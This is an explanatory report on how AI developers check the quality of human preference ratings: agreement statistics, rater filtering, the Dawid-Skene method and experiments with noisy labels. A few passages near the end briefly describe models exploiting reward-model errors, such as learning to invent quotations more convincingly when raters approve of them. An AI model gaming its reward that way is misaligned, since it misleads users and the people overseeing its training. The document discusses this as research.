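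Nvidia was more open, making its HelpSteer2 dataset public. Several people rated the same responses, so outsiders could study where the raters disagreed, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did in *Diverging Preferences*. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons can't be studied this way because they have only one rating each.

### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

Two further papers show that agreement figures depend heavily on the question raters are asked, so the highest published figure does not necessarily indicate the best workforce. *Safe RLHF* (2023) presents a training method in which crowd workers judge helpfulness and safety separately. *RMB* (2024) is a test of reward models for which university students compared responses.

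| Project | Who agreed | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two screened raters | Which response is better | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened raters | Which response is better | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | A crowd worker and a researcher | Which of two responses is better (or more harmful) | About 63% |
| Sparrow | Two raters | Which of three responses is best, without ties | 67% |
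| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowd workers | Which response is more helpful | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowd workers | Which response is safer | 66.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Two crowd workers | Which response is better overall | 61.7% |
| *RMB* | Two students | Which response is more helpful | 70% |
| *RMB* | Two students | Which response is more harmless | 86% |
| GDPval | Two professionals | Which piece of work is better, with half credit for some ties | 70.8% |

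InstructGPT's screened raters appear to beat Sparrow's by more than 5 percentage points. But InstructGPT's figure is for choices between two responses, and corresponds to the kappa of about 0.45 calculated earlier. Sparrow's is for choices among three, where people choosing at random would agree only a third of the time. Its chance-corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.67-0.333}{1-0.333} \approx 0.51$$

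This calculation puts Sparrow slightly ahead, but it assumes that raters chose all the options equally often, which gives a chance agreement of 33%. The Sparrow researchers report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 41%. Raters would agree that often by chance if they chose one option 56% of the time and each of the others 22% of the time. Correcting for 41% puts Sparrow just behind InstructGPT again, by a margin too small to mean anything. The two models' agreement figures may also treat ties differently.

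How ties are treated can matter as much as the number of options. In an invented example, two raters judge 100 pairs of responses and may call a tie. Neither rater calls a tie on 80 pairs, and they agree on 54 of those. One rater calls a tie on 15 pairs, and both do on the other 5.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 67.5% |
| Give half credit when only one rater calls a tie | 66.5% |
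| Make the raters choose, at random if necessary | 64% |
| Count a tie as a third answer | 59% |

The raters and their opinions are the same in every row. Sparrow's researchers used the first method and GDPval's used the second. Leaving out ties makes the raters look better because the remaining pairs are easier on average.

Anthropic's 63% is even harder to compare with the other figures, because it measures agreement between a worker and a researcher. Suppose workers choose the better response 70% of the time and researchers 83% of the time, with independent errors. A worker and a researcher would then agree about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for two workers and 72% for two researchers. Bai and colleagues describe their 63% as poor compared with OpenAI's work, but the gap might be wider or narrower if both companies had measured agreement between the same kinds of people.

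In *RMB*, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, which shows how much agreement can depend on the question alone. Before choosing, the students read lists of what matters in a good answer, partly written by an AI model, which may have raised their agreement. This is another reason not to compare them with raters who had no such lists.

*Safe RLHF* provides a cleaner test of whether separate questions improve agreement, because it used responses from the same round of the project. Workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. Corrected for chance, assuming an even split, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Workers also agreed with the researchers more often when the questions were separate.

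For example, a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month. One response gives a strict diet plan, and the other warns against crash diets and suggests a slower approach. Two raters may agree that the first follows the request more closely and that the second is safer, but disagree about which is better overall. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately avoids this disagreement, but the developer then has to decide how to weigh the two without the raters' input.

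Very common answers also distort the figures, as in the earlier example of two raters checking for harmful content. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters marked whether certain human-like behaviours appeared in a chatbot's replies. They agreed 95.6% of the time on explicit references to a relationship between the user and the AI, but alpha was only 0.10. They agreed 71.7% of the time on signs of agency, with an alpha of 0.25. The figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement on the first behaviour and 62% on the second. A developer could make either set of ratings look better by choosing which measure to report.

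Agreement figures also depend on whether the developer removed poor raters before calculating them. If two careful raters agree 73% of the time and a fifth of the workforce guesses, two raters picked at random agree about 65% of the time. Removing the guessers first raises the figure to 73% without any change in the raters' work. A published figure is much easier to interpret when the developer also states how many people it removed and at what stage.

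### Newer accounts and outside evidence

Some recent papers describe raters in as much detail as the 2022 ones did. Meta published its pass marks and removals for Community Alignment, a public dataset, and OpenAI described how it screened professionals for GDPval, a test of models' work. However, neither paper explains how the company checks the ratings behind its commercial models.

Google disclosed more detail for Sparrow than for the early Gemini models. For Sparrow, DeepMind published the length of the rater tutorials, the pass mark, the agreement figures and the number of comparisons of each type. *Decoding Alignment* found no information in the early Gemini reports about whether Google had filtered its preference data. Sparrow was a research model and Gemini is a commercial product, so the difference in disclosure may reflect commercial secrecy and doesn't show that Google's checks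 became weaker.

A full account of paid raters would still not cover the choices that ChatGPT's users make, which Cai and Li describe as lacking quality control.

Published checks may also have had little effect on the data developers trained on. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that people who train models sometimes know their human ratings may contain mistakes but do nothing special about them, partly because mistakes are hard to find in so much data.

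A company's paper is good evidence of the rules it set, but weaker evidence of how closely managers and raters followed them. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, say they generally told raters to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, but that some raters used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. From the rule alone, readers would probably assume that raters had skipped all such items.

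Outside reports can fill some of the gaps in what developers have disclosed. For example, they described 2024 instructions for Gemini's contractors not to skip specialized prompts, a stricter rule than OpenAI's earlier one.

Outsiders cannot tell from any of this evidence how many ratings were wrong. They would need the individual ratings, a code for each rater and some answers they can check independently. OpenAI released much of this for PRM800K, which was relatively easy to share because the task was mathematics and the prompts contained no customers' private messages.

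## Whether quality control improves the trained model

Developers pay for gold-standard questions, calibration sessions and other checks because they expect a better model in return. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Checks identify poor raters.
2. Removing these raters, or giving their ratings less weight, reduces the error in the data.
3. Less error in the data gives a better reward model.
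4. A better reward model gives a better trained model.

Checks identify people who ignore the task. Nearly every careful rater passes the 20-question gold test described earlier, and almost nobody who guesses does. But checks often miss people who skim, and they can't catch anyone whose mistake is also in the answer key. They remove careless errors much more reliably than errors shared with the answer key, which limits how much they can improve the data.

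### Estimating reliability from the ratings themselves

To drop poor raters or give their ratings less weight, a developer needs an estimate of each rater's reliability. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate reliability without gold questions. Their method alternates between estimating the right answers from the raters' votes and estimating each rater's accuracy from those answers.

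In this invented example, four raters judge six pairs of responses.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Chance that A is better, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 50% | 82% |
| 6 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 5% |

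1. Start with the share of votes for A as the chance that A is better.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by averaging the chances that their answers are right. For rater 1, this is (0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 6, or 75%. Rater 2 also gets 75%, rater 3 gets 67% and rater 4 gets 50%.
3. Convert each accuracy *a* into odds, *a*/(1 − *a*), which gives 3, 3, 2 and 1. For each pair, multiply the odds of the raters who chose A and divide by the odds of those who chose B. Pair 5 was a tie, but the odds now favour A by (3 × 3) / (2 × 1), or 4.5 to 1, which is 82%.
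4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. In the second round, the accuracies are 90%, 90%, 69% and 35%, and the chance that A is better in pair 5 rises to 99%.

This version assumes that A and B are equally likely to be better and gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method instead estimates how often a rater gives each answer depending on which answer is right, so it can detect raters who call too many ties.

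Six pairs are far too few for such confidence. By the second round, rater 4's estimated accuracy is below 50%, so the method counts this rater's vote for B as evidence for A. It also gives raters 1 and 2 high accuracy estimates because they always agree, although they might have copied the same chatbot.

### When most raters share a mistake

The method assumes that raters make independent errors. Suppose five raters judge 100 comparisons, and the longer response is better in 70 of them. Three raters always choose the longer response, while the other two always choose the better one. All five agree on those 70, but in the other 30 the worse response wins three votes to two.

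In the first round, the method estimates an accuracy of 88% for the three raters who go by length and 82% for the two careful raters. It then assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer on each of the 30 disputed pairs. After a few more rounds, it estimates that the three are almost perfect and the careful two are 70% accurate. A simple vote would at least have recorded a 60-to-40 split. A developer who dismissed the lowest-scoring raters would lose the two careful ones, who were the only raters to judge the disputed pairs correctly.

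Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that error rates generally can't be worked out from noisy ratings alone, so their method also uses a small set of trusted labels. In the example above, an expert could check 20 randomly chosen comparisons. As long as the expert doesn't also favour long responses, the raters who go by length would match the expert on about 14 and the careful raters on all 20.

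### Reliability weights in training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies the Dawid-Skene method to preference comparisons, with a tie as a third answer. It then gives a pair more weight in training when reliable raters agree on it, though a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much as an evenly split one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tests whether quality control improves the trained model. It uses several training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. For a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on the MultiPref dataset, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test against a GPT-4 model, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For a Qwen model,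 the AlpacaEval 2 result rose by about a point and the Arena-Hard result fell by about a point.

These gains are modest, and it is not clear that they came from identifying good raters. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in the study, does not include rater identities, so the researchers treated the six positions in each pair's list of ratings as six raters, though each position probably mixes many people's work. The method still improved most results. One reason may be that it classified 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under a simple vote. However, dropping the pairs that raters felt least sure about gave smaller gains on MultiPref, so removing close calls is probably not the whole explanation.

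Most of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had rated very few pairs, so a developer who removed them would be acting on little evidence about them.

### Estimating how carefully users compare responses

Users' comparisons are harder to check because no two users judge the same pair. Cai and Li's 2025 proposal, described earlier, avoids this problem by taking the two responses from models of unequal strength. Under the coin-flip model, a user's choices depend on η, the share of comparisons they pay attention to, and μ, the probability that an attentive user chooses the stronger model's response.

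With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, while a user who pays attention 20% of the time would choose it about 27 times. Cai and Li estimate η with a procedure that, like Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating users' hidden qualities and estimating the parameters of the statistical model.

The choices alone can't determine both μ and how often a user is attentive. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive 20% of the time with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 30 labels and a true value of 0.74, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, which is large compared with the 24 points between 0.74 and a coin toss.

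One study simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, then kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. In four tests, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Stricter filtering eventually made the results worse because too little data remained. When the two responses being compared came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

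The simulated users either followed a reward model's scores or chose at random. The tests therefore support removing users who guess, but they included no careful users with unusual tastes. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless.

### Filtering out careful raters

Paid raters run the same risk when a developer judges them by how often they agree with the majority. In an invented example, 100 raters each compare the same 100 pairs of responses. In 60 pairs one response is clearly better, and in the other 40 the choice between a short answer and a detailed one is a matter of taste.

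| Raters | Number | Agreement with the majority | Kept if the cut-off is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefer short answers | 70 | 100% | Yes |
| Careful, prefer detailed answers | 20 | 60% | No |
| Guess on every pair | 10 | 50% | No |

Among the careful raters, 78% prefer short answers. Before filtering, short answers get 75% of the votes on matters of taste, so the guessers distort the result by only 3 points. After filtering, short answers get 100%, which is 22 points too high. Filtering removes all the careless error but makes the data a much less accurate record of what people want.

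Scoring raters only on the 60 clear pairs would avoid this, since both careful groups would get full marks and the guessers about half. But the developer has to know which pairs are clear, and may misjudge some. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other empathy. They consider both responses reasonable, but treat the practical one as the true preference and a vote for empathy as noise.

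Removing inconsistent raters can also change majority labels, and reportedly flipped 18.6% of them in the PluriHarms analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend dropping or down-weighting ratings that don't reflect a preference, but keeping genuine differences. They also warn that removing every item on which raters disagree excludes genuinely complex cases.

### Experiments that add errors on purpose

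Researchers usually study the effect of errors by adding them to a dataset and training a model on it. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using models that are now long out of date. They used a large reward model to label pairs of responses and treated its labels as correct. They then made 5% to 50% of the labels wrong, trained a small language model on them with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare the trained model with its starting version.

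When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the comparisons when 45% of its labels were wrong, but it did worse than its starting version when the labels were completely random. If these results carry over, cutting errors from 25% to 15% would improve the model noticeably but not dramatically.

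Gao and colleagues also tried keeping only pairs with a clear winner. Filtering at a suitable threshold improved results when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half the data. It did not help with completely random errors, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The test favored filtering because the reward model that identified the clear pairs also supplied the correct answers.

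The most serious challenge to the idea that fewer labelling errors produce a better reward model comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They flipped labels at random in four public datasets and report that reward models' accuracy was largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. Random flips pull the predicted probabilities towards 50%, but the better response usually still scores higher.

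"Largely unaffected" overstates some of the results. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a model that peaks at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that falls to about 55%, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also finds a moderate effect. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on a standard test with the original labels and 80.4% when 25% of them were randomly corrupted.

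### What random flips leave open

Flipping labels at random is still a common way to simulate rater error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it a standard protocol, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses it at rates of up to 30%. It simulates raters who click without reading reasonably well, but not mistakes that many raters share.

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in each of two datasets. In one, the errors are random. In the other, they all occur when raters compare a confident false answer with a cautious correct one, and the raters always choose the false one. Only the second dataset teaches the reward model to favour confident falsehoods.

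Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters but the type doesn't. They tested three types: random flips, errors that are more likely on close pairs, and random disturbances to each response's score. None of these consistently favours a feature such as length or confidence, so the conclusion doesn't cover errors that do. Unlike most studies, *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted the ratings systematically, and found that performance stayed stable. However, it tested a general shift in ratings, not a preference for one kind of wrong answer.

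Human labels can be less accurate than random ones. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's judgments of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's actual reward in 60% of comparisons on one dataset and 55% on another. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so unless the excess is due to chance, people were probably judging by something else, such as how smooth the movement looked. If so, making them more attentive could make their labels worse.

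### Labels that a reward model does not learn

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which human labels a reward model fails to learn. It compared a public reward model before and after it was trained on Anthropic-HH. Across 160,800 pairs, the model agreed with the human label 57% of the time before this training and 74% after, so it still disagreed with 26% of the labels in a dataset used to train it.

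The next table groups the pairs by whether each version agreed with the human label. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used as another judge, agreed with the human label.

| Before training | After training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
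| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference between the responses in 73% of all pairs, and the last column must leave these out.

Some of the labels that the reward model never learned are probably wrong. If so, the model avoided learning some bad labels even without quality control. But the 26% does not measure raters' mistakes, because the reward model was also small, many of the pairs were nearly indistinguishable, and two AI models can share a bias. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise in the same dataset at 39%, far above the share of clear mistakes that Yeh and colleagues found there. Such high estimates probably include close calls and differences in taste.

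A model is least likely to learn labels that conflict with the rest of its data. A mistake that raters make consistently is easier to learn, so it would tend to be among the 74%. Revel and colleagues found a possible example when they had an AI model reword a sample of the responses. When the rewording made the preferred response less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would stop matching the human label rose by 13%.

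### From the reward model to the trained model

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks two responses correctly, but the final stage of training also depends on the size of the differences in reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a new kind of reward model on simulated movement tasks. It was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary one, with most differences within the margin of error, yet the systems trained with it performed better. The researchers suspect that its rewards were better scaled. A quality check could therefore improve the trained model even if the reward model's accuracy hardly changes.

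Accuracy can also make a reward model look safer than it is. Suppose a reward model is right about 99% of a model's responses but wrongly gives the other 1% a very high score. These mistakes would barely lower its accuracy in a test on random responses. But if the model writes 100 responses to a prompt and training favours the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that they include at least one of these mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* similarly argues that this stage of training amplifies a reward model's errors.

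Better ratings improve the trained model most if they correct rating mistakes that the model would otherwise learn to exploit. Removing raters who guess makes the rewards less noisy, but if the remaining raters approve of invented quotations, the model will learn to invent them more convincingly.

### More labels or better labels

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer good ones. Suppose it wants to learn *p*, the share of comparisons in which the shorter response is better, and each label is wrong at random with probability *e*. The share of labels that favour the shorter response is then

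$$q = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

To recover *p*, the developer subtracts *e* and divides by 1 − 2*e*. The division also magnifies the sampling error, so near an even split each label carries information in proportion to (1 − 2*e*)². The number of error-free labels that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

| What the developer buys | Error rate | Equivalent error-free labels |
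|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs with one rating each | 25% | 2,500 |
| 5,000 pairs with one better rating each | 15% | 2,450 |
| 3,333 pairs, decided by a majority of three raters who are each wrong 25% of the time | 16% | About 1,600 |

Cutting the error rate from 25% to 15% would thus justify paying almost twice as much per label. With a budget of 10,000 cheap ratings, it is also better to rate 10,000 pairs once each than to rate a third as many pairs three times each. This supports OpenAI's decision to have only one person label most InstructGPT comparisons. But the Dawid-Skene method needs several people to rate the same pairs. OpenAI's summarization team compromised by giving only some of the questions to more than one rater.

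But if the answer is one-sided, with the shorter response better in 95% of comparisons, the 5,000 more accurate labels are worth about 30% more than the 10,000 cheap ones, because random errors then cause most of the variation in the votes.

A single error rate is also a simplification, because a rater's accuracy depends on both their ability and how far apart the two responses are, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. A rater who is wrong 25% of the time overall might be wrong on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones. By the formula, their label on an easy pair is worth 81 times as much as one on a hard pair.

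The formula also leaves out what the labels are about. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from a safety dataset outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic-HH, and that adding more data of the same kind sometimes made reward models worse on a general test. A developer whose model gives poor medical answers will gain little from another 10,000 comparisons of poems, however carefully people rate them.

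The calculation fails when raters share an error. The formula gives labels that are wrong 60% of the time the same value as labels that are wrong 40% of the time, because a developer who knew that most labels were wrong could reverse them. A developer who doesn't know this will train the model on the wrong answers, however many labels it buys. It would do better to spend the money on having specialists check a random sample of finished comparisons. A shared error that affects 20% of all pairs should appear about 20 times in a sample of 100, provided the specialists don't make the same mistake.
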